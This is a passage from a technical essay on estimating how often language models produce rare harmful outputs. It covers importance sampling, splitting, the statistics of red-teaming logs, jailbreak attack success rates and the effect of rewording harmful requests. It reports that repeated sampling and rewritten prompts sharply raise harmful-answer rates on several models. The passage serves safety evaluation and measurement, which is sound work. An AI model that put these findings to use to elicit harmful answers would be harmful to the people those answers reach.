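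When every group gets the same number of places, doubling the number of groups leaves fewer answers in each, so it helps only if it more than halves the (weighted) variation of ψ within groups.

No grouping helps when a failure can't be predicted from the earlier text. For example, if a dangerous dose depends on one unlikely digit and nothing before it makes that digit more likely, all the partial answers have nearly the same ψ until the digit appears.

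*Twisted sequential Monte Carlo*, from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), tries to learn ψ. It trains a "twist" function to estimate how likely each partial answer is to end in failure, then uses those estimates to steer generation. The method aims to make each partial answer as common at each step as it is among the openings of complete answers that fail. A good twist can make failures very common, but training it requires samples, and a twist that undervalues one kind of failure will miss it, just as a poor proposal does.

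### Toxic stories

Liu and colleagues first tested the ensemble on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. They estimated how often a 20-token continuation gets a high toxicity score. For a prompt about a girl who finds a huge cabinet, a million direct draws gave a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Each run of each method used 14,336 samples, and Liu and colleagues report 40 runs. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues each used 10,240 of those samples for training.

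| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation across runs | Runs with an estimate of zero | Gain over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.2 |
| Ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.4 |
| Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.2 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 0.6 |
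| Direct sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 1 |

The gain is the number of direct draws needed to match the precision of one sample from the method. Liu and colleagues don't report it for the two trained methods, so the gains for those two come from applying their formula to the published spreads.

The best ensemble was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and the standard deviation of its estimate was larger than the rate being estimated. The average over all the runs was within 4% of the reference, but most testers will have only one run, and they can't infer much about its accuracy from that average. A typical run probably underestimates the rate, while a few runs overestimate it by enough to bring the average close to the reference.

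Even the average's closeness to the reference is partly luck, because with a standard deviation of 2.00, the average of 40 runs has a standard error of about 25% of the true rate. The reference is no more precise, since a rate of 1.24 in 100,000 among a million draws means 13 toxic stories, which gives a standard error of 28%. Liu and colleagues rank the methods mainly by how far their averages fall from this reference, but with errors this large, differences between 1%, 4% and 10% are meaningless. (The share of zero estimates for the ensembles also fits 34 runs, not 40, so some runs may be missing.) The spread across runs is better evidence, and it favours grouping by activations. The rarity of zero estimates also favours it, though an estimate above zero can still be far off.

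Across four prompts, the selected activation-based groupings all had gains above 1, while random groupings had gains between 0.15 and 0.33. Liu and colleagues tried many combinations of layer and switching point, so the best results somewhat overstate the method's performance. On one prompt, grouping by score alone gave an average within 0.6% of the reference even though its gain was below 1.

### Harmful requests

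The test on Llama-3.1-8B is fairer in this respect, because Liu and colleagues used the kind of activations that had been most reliable on the stories. They took one StrongREJECT request per category and ran each method five times with 1,024 samples. The trained methods used 768 of these for training. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers in the three categories that the main text reports, with the standard deviation across runs. The last column gives the standard deviation that an estimate from 1,024 direct draws would have.

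| Category | 10,000 direct draws | Ensemble, activations then score | Angell and colleagues' method | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Spread of 1,024 direct draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59 | 2.23 ± 0.52 | 1.79 ± 0.63 | 1.18 ± 0.54 | ± 0.50 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79 | 3.19 ± 0.76 | 2.13 ± 0.72 | 0.79 ± 0.42 | ± 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.07 | 0.57 ± 0.13 | 0 | ± 0.16 |

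The ensemble came closest to the reference for all three requests. But for the first two it was no more precise than plain counting, which is simpler. It also hardly made failures more common. For the disinformation request, 2.9% of its final answers were harmful, against 2.6% of the direct draws. Its spread was clearly smaller only for illegal goods, the request with the rarest failures, and five runs are too few to measure a spread well.

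This test was hard for the trained methods, which had 256 samples left for the estimate and found at most six harmful answers per run on average. In their own experiments, Angell and colleagues trained one proposal for many requests, which takes much less compute per request. None of the failures in this test is rare enough to need a special method, so it doesn't show how well the ensemble works on large models when direct counting fails.

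### Changing the definition afterwards

Testers often revise what counts as a failure after they have seen some outputs. Liu and colleagues imitated this with the prompt about the rhinoceros that Dorman and colleagues had also used. They ran every method with a toxicity threshold of 5, then lowered the threshold and recalculated the rate from the same samples. The rates are per 100,000:

| Score that counts as toxic | Direct reference | Ensemble, activations then score | Ensemble, score only | Angell and colleagues' method | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo |
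|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 4.5 or more | 6.6 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| 4 or more | 12.2 | 12.1 | 11.8 | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| 3 or more | 28.9 | 28.5 | 33.0 | 12.1 | 11.3 |

Under the widest definition, the two trained methods underestimated the frequency by about 60%. The three activation-based ensembles were within about 2%, and the ensemble that used only the score overestimated it by 14%.

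The trained methods had learned to produce very toxic stories and rarely produced mildly toxic ones. Liu and colleagues point out that an ideal proposal for the old definition would never produce the newly added failures, so no reweighting could recover them. A real proposal produces a few, but nearly every run comes out too low, as with the medical proposal that almost never invents a source. They also derive a lower limit for the squared relative error with n draws:

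(ρ²/η − 1) / n,

where ρ is the new failures' share of all failures under the wider definition and η is how often the old proposal produces them. For that proposal, ρ is 0.9 and η is one in a million. With 1,000 draws, that gives the relative standard error of 2,850% found earlier.

### Several modes from one run

The estimator is unbiased for any class of outputs, so one run gives unbiased estimates of how often invented sources, reversed findings and dangerous doses each occur, even if the program grouped the answers only by their references. The tester must define these modes without looking at that run, because finding and counting modes in the same sample biases the estimates.

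An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Suppose 12 groups have equal numbers of places, and one group, the answers with unremarkable references, has 90% of the weight. Each answer in that group then weighs 10.8 times as much as a direct draw would. If all the dangerous doses come from that group, their estimated frequency has about 11 times the variance of direct sampling, because improving the estimate for invented sources took sampling effort away from these answers. A judge's false flag in that group also counts 10.8 times as much as it would in a direct sample.

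The threshold experiment avoided this problem because stories become mildly toxic before they become very toxic, so the same groups suited both. A dangerous dose isn't a milder form of an invented source, so a tester who wants both frequencies should group by a separate signal for each, accept more groups, and compare the precision for each mode with that of direct sampling.

Copies also share their openings, so 50 dangerous doses in a run may all come from one partial answer. The binomial intervals and the estimate of unseen modes don't apply, because they require independent draws. Estimates for different modes are also correlated. Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the correlations in large samples, but the simplest way to measure the uncertainty of a frequency, or of a ratio between modes, is to repeat the whole run several times.

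### A small probability as a product of larger ones

*Adaptive multilevel splitting* also copies promising samples, but it discards the others completely. It scores a set of samples, sets a threshold that, say, the top 10% pass, and replaces the rest with copies of those that passed. It then changes the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a sample back below the threshold, and repeats the process with a higher threshold until the samples reach the failure. If L₁, L₂ and so on are the thresholds, then

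P(failure) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × …

If a dangerous dose appears in 1 in 100,000 outputs, that frequency could be the product of five stage probabilities of 10% each. With 1,000 independent samples per stage, the estimate would have a relative standard error of 21%. Direct sampling would need about 2.2 million draws to match that. In practice the copies resemble each other, so the error is larger. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses the same product for models whose internals the tester can't see.

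Changing a text slightly without ruining it is hard, so *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to a model's activations instead. It studies a benchmark by Wu and Hilton in which only the input is random. A failure occurs when one particular token ranks highest, and the score is that token's lead over the highest-ranked other token. The method fits a probability distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce just before the final step. As the threshold rises, it moves samples under that distribution in small random steps that tend towards typical activations.

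The paper tested this on models with one, two and four layers, for tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. Quadratic logit decomposition divides each activation into two parts and recombines the parts from different samples as if they were independent. It avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

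The paper also criticises how researchers had compared such methods. To keep estimates of zero from counting as infinite errors, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester doesn't have. The paper's alternative is the adjustable loss mentioned earlier. For a true probability q and an estimate p,

loss = the integral from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt.

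The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. If ε is negligible, the loss for an estimate ten times too low is equal to the loss for one ten times too high when α is 1.5, and 4.8 times as large when α is 2. Splitting came first or about tied for first when α was 1.5, and the decomposition beat it when α was 2.

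Overestimating a failure's frequency may be the safer error when deciding whether the failure is rare enough to accept. Overestimates are a poor basis for comparing modes, though, because a bias that grows with rarity makes the rarest modes look too common relative to the others.

For now, neither activation-based method can estimate how often a model invents a source. Both deal with a single token rather than a judged answer, and they were tested on random tokens, not real requests. Splitting is also unbiased only for the fitted distribution, which treats the coordinates of the activations as independent after rescaling. Some of the activations it samples may not correspond to any text, whereas the original model wrote every answer in a weighted ensemble.

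## Why red-teaming tallies are not frequencies

All the sampling methods described so far depend on the tester knowing how each answer entered the sample. Red-teaming logs rarely contain that information. They record prompts and outputs from people or programs trying to make a model fail, and they often contain far more failures than a random sample would. The number of times a failure mode appears in a log therefore usually can't be treated as its frequency in the model's outputs.

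*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that people traditionally used red teaming to discover what can go wrong, but increasingly use it for measurement. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, which is normally the share of harmful goals that the attackers achieved, not the share of attacks that worked.

Red-teaming practices cause two kinds of error. If attempts depend on each other, the estimate can still be right on average, but the usual confidence interval is too narrow. If the tester selects attempts or outputs with unknown probabilities, the estimate is biased. Collecting more data the same way doesn't remove this bias and only makes the wrong number look more precise. It also won't reveal a failure mode that the attackers' prompts never trigger.

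### Many attempts from few seeds

Red-teamers often start from a short list of prompts, called *seeds*, and try many variations of each. Suppose a tester makes 50 attempts from each of 20 seeds. Five seeds lead to 20 failures each, and the other 15 to none. The failure rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be 0.95 percentage points and the 95% interval would run from 8.1% to 11.9%. But the result depends mostly on which seeds the tester happened to choose. With three bad seeds instead of five, the rate would have been 6%, and with seven it would have been 14%.

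The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how similar the attempts from one seed are. It is 0 if the seed makes no difference and 1 if all attempts from a seed have the same result. With m attempts per seed, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than for independent attempts by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

In the example, ρ is about 0.3, so the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3, or 15.7. The 1,000 attempts therefore provide about as much information as 64 independent ones. More attempts from the same 20 seeds would add almost no information, because the equivalent number of independent attempts can never exceed 20/0.3, or about 67. If the tester had instead made two attempts from each of 500 seeds, with the same correlation, the 1,000 attempts would have been equivalent to about 770 independent ones.

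*Clustered standard errors* allow for this dependence without a separate estimate of ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for tests whose questions come in related groups. For yes-or-no failures, the formula is nearly the same as

standard error = (1/n) × √(the sum, over seeds, of (failures from the seed − attempts from the seed × overall rate)²).

At the overall rate of 10%, we would expect five failures per seed. The five bad seeds each exceed that by 15, and the other 15 seeds each fall short by 5, so the squared deviations sum to 5 × 225 + 15 × 25 = 1,500. The standard error is √1,500 / 1,000, or 3.9 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 2% to 18%.

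Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for test results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10. Miller also warns against pooling repeated answers to one question as if they were independent. A tester does this by counting every attempt in a red-teaming log separately.

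The *cluster bootstrap* is useful for quantities with no simple error formula, such as the ratio between the rates of two failure modes. The tester draws 20 seeds at random with replacement, keeps all the attempts from each, and recalculates the quantity. After repeating this several thousand times, the tester takes the middle 95% of the results as the 95% confidence interval. For the failure rate in the example, this interval runs from 4% to 18%.

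Neither method is reliable with very few seeds. If a mode appeared under only one of the 20 seeds, 36% of the bootstrap samples would leave it out. If it never appeared, both methods would give a zero-width interval. The rule of three still works if the tester applies it to seeds instead of attempts. When none of 20 randomly chosen seeds leads to a dangerous dose in 50 attempts, up to 14% of all such seeds might still do so.

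Both methods also assume that the seeds are independent. If a tester writes new seeds by adapting an earlier success, the new seeds belong in the same cluster as that success. A search in which every prompt descends from the same early success has only one cluster, so its log cannot yield a standard error.

Public prompt collections have a similar problem. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) looked for near-copies among the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench. Over 45% were nearly identical to at least one other prompt, with a similarity of 0.95 or more, and over 11% were almost exact copies. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench had fewer duplicates, with 16% at that threshold compared with 3.5% for the maths problems.

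Near-duplicate prompts in AdvBench weaken Kaur's upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate of a model that handles every prompt safely. If the 520 prompts carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the bound rises to about 3%.

A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also noticed the repetition, describing many AdvBench prompts as only superficially different. Others got more variety by collecting attempts from a diverse group of people, but one of them acknowledged that even creative attackers can't guarantee a representative set.

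### Prompts and outputs that the tester selects

A red-teamer who sees a prompt fail will usually try it again, and will drop one that seems harmless. Even a simple rule like this distorts the measured failure rate. Suppose half the prompts on a long list fail 50% of the time and the other half never fail. The tester tries each prompt once and makes nine more attempts only if the first one fails. About 42% of all the attempts will then be failures, although the average failure rate across the prompts is 25%.

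On average, a prompt of the failing kind gets 5.5 attempts and produces 2.75 failures, while a harmless prompt gets one attempt. The log therefore has a failure rate of 2.75/6.5, or 42%. If the tester instead averages the failure rates of individual prompts, the result is 14%, because half the prompts of the failing kind pass their only attempt and are logged with a rate of zero. Testing more prompts would not correct either estimate.

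Medical and commercial experiments that shift people toward the better-looking option have the same problem. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues simulated an experiment with two equally good options in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019). After the halfway point, 90% of new observations went to whichever option had the higher average so far. Each option's final average was biased downward, because an option that did badly early on by chance got few further observations to correct its average.

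Searches also overstate the failure rate of the prompt that produces the most failures. If a program tries 100 wordings 100 times each, and every wording fails 1% of the time, the wording with the most failures will have a recorded rate of about 4% on average. The tester can correct this by drawing fresh answers to that wording, which give an unbiased rate for that wording alone, and calculating the usual intervals from them.

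Stopping at the first failure causes a different error. Suppose a tester repeats each prompt until the model fails, then moves on to the next. If half the prompts cause a failure 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, the first group takes 2 attempts per prompt on average and the second takes 100. The log then contains about two failures for every 102 attempts, a rate of about 2%, although the average failure rate across prompts is 25.5%.

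This rule also distorts the comparison between modes, because every prompt contributes exactly one failure. If the first kind of prompt produces only invented sources and the second only dangerous doses, the two modes will look equally common even though their frequencies differ by a factor of 50. For a single prompt, however, the first failure gives an unbiased indication of the modes' relative frequencies. In the medical example, the first failure is an invented source 90.1% of the time, which equals that mode's share of all failures.

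Keeping only the successful attempts removes the denominator, as with the log of dangerous doses in the first section. The relative frequencies of the failures are preserved if the tester drew the answers directly and saved every failure, but not if the tester saved only the interesting ones. For example, a tester who keeps every dangerous dose but only one in 50 invented sources turns a ratio of 1 to 100 into 1 to 2.

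Removing duplicates makes sense when the aim is a varied collection of examples, but it distorts the counts. Suppose a log has 100 invented sources and ten reversed findings, and removing similar answers leaves 15 invented sources and all ten reversed findings. Invented sources now look 1.5 times as common as reversed findings instead of ten times. If only one example of each mode is kept, every mode appears exactly once, which also makes the Good-Turing estimate of unseen failures useless.

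How a tester should treat duplicate bad answers depends on where they came from. If the model gave the same bad answer in several independent draws, the repetition is evidence of how common that answer is, and the tester should count every copy. If the copies came from a red-teamer repeatedly submitting slightly altered prompts, they are not independent, and the tester should keep them but group them in one cluster.

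### Counting a success if any of k tries works

Many red-teaming studies make several tries at each goal and count a success if any of them works. As in the tests by Angell and colleagues, k independent tries turn a failure rate of p into

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A failure rate of 1% counted over 100 tries therefore becomes 63%. For the medical example, the rates are:

| Mode | One answer | Any of 100 | Any of 10,000 | Any of a million |
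|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, invented source | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| B, reversed finding | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% | 100% |
| C, dangerous dose | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.99% |

With 10,000 tries, invented sources look about ten times as common as dangerous doses instead of 100 times. With a million tries, all three modes look equally common.

The original rate usually can't be recovered. If 63% of prompts fail at least once in 100 tries, every prompt might fail 1% of the time, or 63% of the prompts might always fail and the rest never. The average failure rate could be anywhere between 1% and 63%, and only the separate counts for each prompt can narrow that range.

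Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. The study drew 392 answers per prompt for the first method and had a scoring program pick the one to judge, but it drew only one answer per prompt for the second. It reported attack success rates of 0.89 for the first and 0.31 for the second, and concluded that the first was more effective. With 392 tries, even a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once.

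They then repeated part of the study with two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 answers to each of 100 prompts under each of 49 decoding settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the rate at which at least one of 49 answers succeeded rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts worked less often, while others went from practically never working to working occasionally. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-answer average, but even a small chance of success per answer makes at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

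Repeated tries may also explain much of the apparent success of elaborate jailbreaks. Another study compared 17 methods, counting a success if any of about 50 tries worked, but its baseline used only one answer to each unmodified prompt. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 0.31 and the best method reached 0.88. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 answers to each of the same 160 unmodified prompts, at a temperature of 2, and got 0.83. They used a different judge, so the comparison is approximate, but most of the 17 methods had scored below 0.6.

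### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for meaningfully comparing two attack success rates. *Conceptual coherence* means that the quantities behind the rates are worth comparing. Comparing how often a single answer succeeds with how often at least one of 392 answers succeeds fails this condition, however many prompts the study uses. *Measurement validity* means that each rate accurately measures the quantity it stands for. To check either condition, researchers have to specify what counts as a success, the intended distribution of harmful goals, and what the attackers may do.

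The 160 prompts give an example of poor validity. Ten of them were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the rules for only one. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A high success rate on these prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

Judges can also create a difference where none exists. In a hypothetical example, two models each fail 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 for the first model, and 0.90 and 0.70 for the second, the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. Equal accuracy doesn't prevent this, because misses lower the measured rate while false alarms raise it.

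Comparing failure modes is harder still, because each mode usually has its own prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. If medical prompts elicit failures 10% of the time and fraud prompts 30%, the fraud prompts may be the easier test. The two rates are comparable if each set of prompts follows the distribution of such requests in real use, but benchmark designers rarely choose prompts that way.

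Red teaming is still useful for finding failures, and Chouldechova and colleagues say their criticism does not apply to work that serves as an "existence proof". But they note that a study can rarely correct its rates afterwards unless it kept very detailed logs. They had to run new experiments because the existing records were insufficient.

### Weighting attempts by their recorded probabilities

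A log can give valid frequencies if it records the probability of choosing each prompt. Suppose a program picks prompts from a fixed list, and the tester wants the average failure rate over that list. Let D(c) be the share of prompt c in the average, and e_t(c) the probability that the program picks c at attempt t, given everything that has happened so far. *Inverse-probability weighting* estimates the frequency of mode A over T attempts as

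F̂(A) = (1/T) × the sum of D(c)/e_t(c) over the attempts that end in mode A,

where c is the prompt that the program picked at each attempt. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) describes this kind of weighting as standard for experiments that adapt as they go.

It works for the same reason as importance weighting. Whatever happened in earlier attempts, the next one contributes on average

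the sum, over prompts c, of e_t(c) × (D(c)/e_t(c)) × f(A | c) = F(A).

This is true at every attempt, so the average over all attempts is also right. Hadad and colleagues prove a more general form of this result. The program can therefore favour the prompts that have failed most, but every prompt on the list must have some chance of selection at every attempt, and the tester must fix the number of attempts in advance.

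Suppose the list has 100 wordings, each with an equal share. One fails 50% of the time and the others 1%, so the average failure rate is 1.5%. The program picks the bad wording in 90% of attempts and chooses at random from the whole list in the other 10%. The bad wording then has a selection probability of 0.901 and a weight of 0.01/0.901, or 0.011. Each other wording has a selection probability of 0.001 and a weight of 0.01/0.001, or 10. The raw failure rate in the log is 45%, but the weighted estimate is 1.5% on average.

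The estimate isn't very precise, however. In 1,000 attempts, the bad wording causes about 450 failures and all the other wordings together cause about one, yet that one failure makes up two thirds of the estimate. The relative standard error is 67%, compared with 26% for 1,000 attempts chosen at random from the list. It could be far higher without the 10% of random choices, which keep every weight at or below 10.

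Hadad and colleagues show that the weighted estimate may not follow a normal distribution even in very large samples, so the usual confidence intervals can be wrong. They reduce the influence of attempts with very large weights, which introduces a small bias that disappears as the sample grows. Their method can't help with a prompt that the search abandons after a few tries. *Demystifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (2024) reviews several such methods and finds that none solves every problem. Reweighting can make estimates less precise, and it may not work if the decision to stop depends on the results.

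The pooled weights used in multistate reweighting also lose their exact guarantee when the search adapts. *Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (2009) introduced a method that uses earlier results to choose each new proposal, then weights all the samples against the mixture of every proposal used. An early result can affect its own weight because it influences the later proposals in the mixture.

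For example, suppose a failure has a frequency of 10% and the tester draws one answer from the target. If it fails, the tester draws the second from an altered copy that fails 90% of the time. Otherwise, the second answer also comes from the target. After an initial failure, the equal mixture of target and copy has a failure rate of 50%, so each failure gets a weight of 0.2 (10% divided by 50%), and the estimate averages 19%. After an initial good answer, the estimate averages 5%. Since the first answer fails one time in ten, the overall average is 6.4%, which is biased below the true 10%. Weighting each answer only against the distribution it came from gives the correct average of 10%.

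The bias may be small with large samples, but Marin, Pudlo and Sedki (2012) note in *Consistency of the Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* that earlier theory didn't control it. Their proof that the estimate approaches the true value covers only a modified method and requires further conditions. The modified method chooses each proposal using only the latest sample, makes each sample larger than the last, and applies the pooled weights only at the end.

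Human red-teamers can't state how likely they were to think of a given prompt. Without recorded selection probabilities, a tally shows that certain failure modes exist but not how common they are, and reweighting the tally later can't fix this. The simplest solution for future logs is to reserve a fixed share of the attempts for prompts drawn at random from the population of interest, and to estimate frequencies from those attempts alone.

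According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), the US tax authority uses some audits to recover money from returns that look suspicious, and a separate programme of random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. The random audits also supply training data for a program that picks suspicious returns. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers. In red teaming, the only drawback is that most random attempts find nothing. If a tester reserves 200 of 1,000 attempts for random sampling and sees no failure among them, the failure rate is probably below 1.5%. The other 800 attempts, which target suspected failures, can't support that conclusion.

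### How software testers estimate what they have missed

Software testers have studied a similar problem in *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to ecologists sampling insects in a rainforest, with each kind of program behaviour as a species. The aim is to estimate the *residual risk*, the probability that the next input triggers a bug when none has appeared so far. This can't exceed the probability that the next input reaches a new part of the program, which testers can estimate with the Good-Turing formula.

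The formula requires independent draws, which *blackbox* fuzzing provides because it ignores earlier results. *Greybox* fuzzing, like most red teaming, instead keeps inputs that reached something new and varies them. Böhme tested several estimators on six programs with a greybox fuzzer and found that they worked reasonably well and became more accurate as the campaigns grew longer.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme and Liyanage, 2021) reports that estimators for blackbox fuzzing "systematically and substantially under-estimate the true risk" in greybox campaigns. The fuzzer's chance of finding a particular bug rises as it identifies promising inputs, but the estimators don't account for this. A tester who stops when the estimate looks low enough might have needed to continue for orders of magnitude longer.

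Estimators designed for adaptive campaigns have large errors too. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) tested three such estimators of the probability that a fuzzer's next input would reach new code. They used eight programs, with 20 campaigns of 24 hours each. One estimator was typically about 2,600 times too low. Another was typically about 70 times too high. It makes a separate estimate for each seed and averages them according to how often the fuzzer uses each seed. Its error is partly due to assuming a 50% chance of a discovery for any seed that the fuzzer hasn't used yet.

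Lee and Böhme's own version reduced the overestimate to a factor of about 33. One input can reach hundreds of new parts of a program at once, which makes the usual count of singletons jump. Their estimator effectively counts the inputs that contain something unique, so such an input counts only once. In blackbox fuzzing, where the distribution stays fixed, this cut the typical error to a fifth. A tester whose failure labels overlap could use the same correction by counting an answer once even if it contains several modes that appear nowhere else.

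One proposed remedy for adaptive bias is to wait until the number of program parts reached exactly once equals the number reached exactly twice, in the hope that feedback from earlier inputs no longer matters much by then. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this by comparing greybox with blackbox campaigns and by using artificial programs whose reachable parts are known.

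Even a perfect estimate of residual risk would apply to the fuzzer's next input rather than an ordinary user's. That may be the right quantity to estimate for security, because attackers can run fuzzers too. But most users of a language model aren't trying to make it fail, and they may encounter failures that no red-teamer was looking for.

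## From the prompts tested to the prompts users send

The rate at which ordinary users encounter a failure is F(A), the average introduced in the first section, which weights each prompt c's failure rate f(A | c) by D(c), the prompt's share of everything users send. Neither a red-teaming log nor the failure rate on a single prompt gives this average, even if a tester has measured that prompt's rate accurately by importance sampling. An error in D can distort F(A) as much as an error in f.

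### One risky prompt in a hundred

Suppose that 99% of the prompts users send lead to a dangerous dose in 1 answer in a million, and the other 1% lead to one in 1 answer in 100. The overall frequency is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000101,

or about 1 in 10,000. The risky 1% of prompts cause 99% of the failures.

If a test set contains equal numbers of risky and other prompts, the failure rate in the test is 1 in 200, about 50 times too high. But a small random sample of real prompts can easily give an estimate that is far too low. A sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no risky ones. The estimate will then be around 1 in a million, 100 times too low, even if the tester draws a million answers to each prompt.

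It is better to use a new random prompt for every answer. The number of failures then follows a binomial distribution with frequency F(A), however much the prompts differ, so the usual confidence intervals apply. If the failure frequency is 1 in 10,000, estimating it with a relative standard error of 20% takes about 250,000 answers.

### Weighting groups of prompts

A *stratified estimate* needs far fewer answers. The tester sorts prompts into groups, measures the failure rate in each, and weights it by the group's share of real use:

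F̂(A) = the sum, over groups g, of W(g) × f̂(A | g),

where W(g) is the share of group g in use and f̂(A | g) is its failure rate in the test. Suppose the tester draws 5,000 answers to risky prompts and 5,000 to ordinary ones, each to a different prompt. A typical run has 50 failures in the risky group and none in the other. The estimate is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0, or 1 in 10,000.

The tester can get the same result by weighting each answer by its group's share of use divided by its group's share of the test. This weight is 0.02 for answers to risky prompts and 1.98 for answers to ordinary ones. The 50 failures each have a weight of 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, again 1 in 10,000.

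So there was nothing wrong with the half-and-half test set except the way the tester averaged the results. It is even close to the best possible design. The variance of a stratified estimate is

the sum, over groups, of W(g)² × f(A | g) × (1 − f(A | g)) / n(g),

where n(g) is the number of answers in the group. For a fixed total, this is smallest when n(g) is proportional to W(g) × √(f(A | g) × (1 − f(A | g))). That product is 0.00099 for the ordinary prompts and 0.000995 for the risky ones, so the groups should be almost equal in size. With 10,000 answers, the relative standard error is 20%, the same as for 250,000 answers to random prompts.

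The estimate is weakest for the ordinary group. By the rule of three, no failures in 5,000 answers is compatible with a failure rate of up to 6 in 10,000, which would be six times the estimated total. The tester would need about 300,000 failure-free answers to ordinary prompts to show that these prompts add at most a tenth of that total.

The tester also has to know what share of real use each group of prompts makes up. If risky prompts make up 2% of use instead of the assumed 1%, the true frequency is twice the estimate. Sorting 10,000 randomly chosen user prompts into the groups would measure a 1% share with a relative standard error of about 10%. The shares can change after release, but the tester can then update the estimate without drawing new answers.

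Knowing the shares isn't enough if the test prompts don't represent their groups. If the tester's risky prompts are the worst ones that red-teamers found, they will fail more often than the group does, and you can't tell how much more from the group's share. The sorting rule must also be the same for user prompts and test prompts. Suppose a classifier wrongly puts 1 in 100 ordinary prompts into the risky group, which doubles that group's apparent share from 1% to 2%. If the test prompts are drawn from user prompts sorted by the classifier, half of those in the risky group are ordinary, which halves the group's failure rate to 1 in 200, and the two errors cancel. If the tester wrote the risky prompts by hand, the failure rate isn't halved, so the estimate is twice as high as it should be.

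The relative frequencies of failure modes also depend on the mix of prompts. Suppose 10% of users' prompts ask for references and 1% ask about doses. If the model invents a source in 0.1% of its answers about references and recommends a dangerous dose in 0.1% of its answers about doses, users will encounter invented sources ten times as often as dangerous doses. In a test set with equal numbers of each kind of prompt, the two failures would appear equally common.

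### Rewording the same request

Sorting prompts by topic can leave huge differences within a group. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 non-adversarial rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version by importance sampling. They give these results for two of the requests:

| Request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewrites |
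|---|---|---|---|
| How to make someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 0.15% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 0.14% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| How to spread xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 in 10 million | 19% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

The smallest of these estimates are unreliable, and the highest of 25 tends to be too high. But direct sampling confirmed that the wording matters. Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests with the original wording and to 61% with the most harmful rewrite. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

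Some rewrites changed the request as well as the wording. In one original prompt, the user wants to dispute a card payment to "trick" a shop into giving a refund. The rewrite doesn't mention tricking the shop, so a model might reasonably be more willing to help. Part of the variation therefore comes from differences in what the user is asking for.

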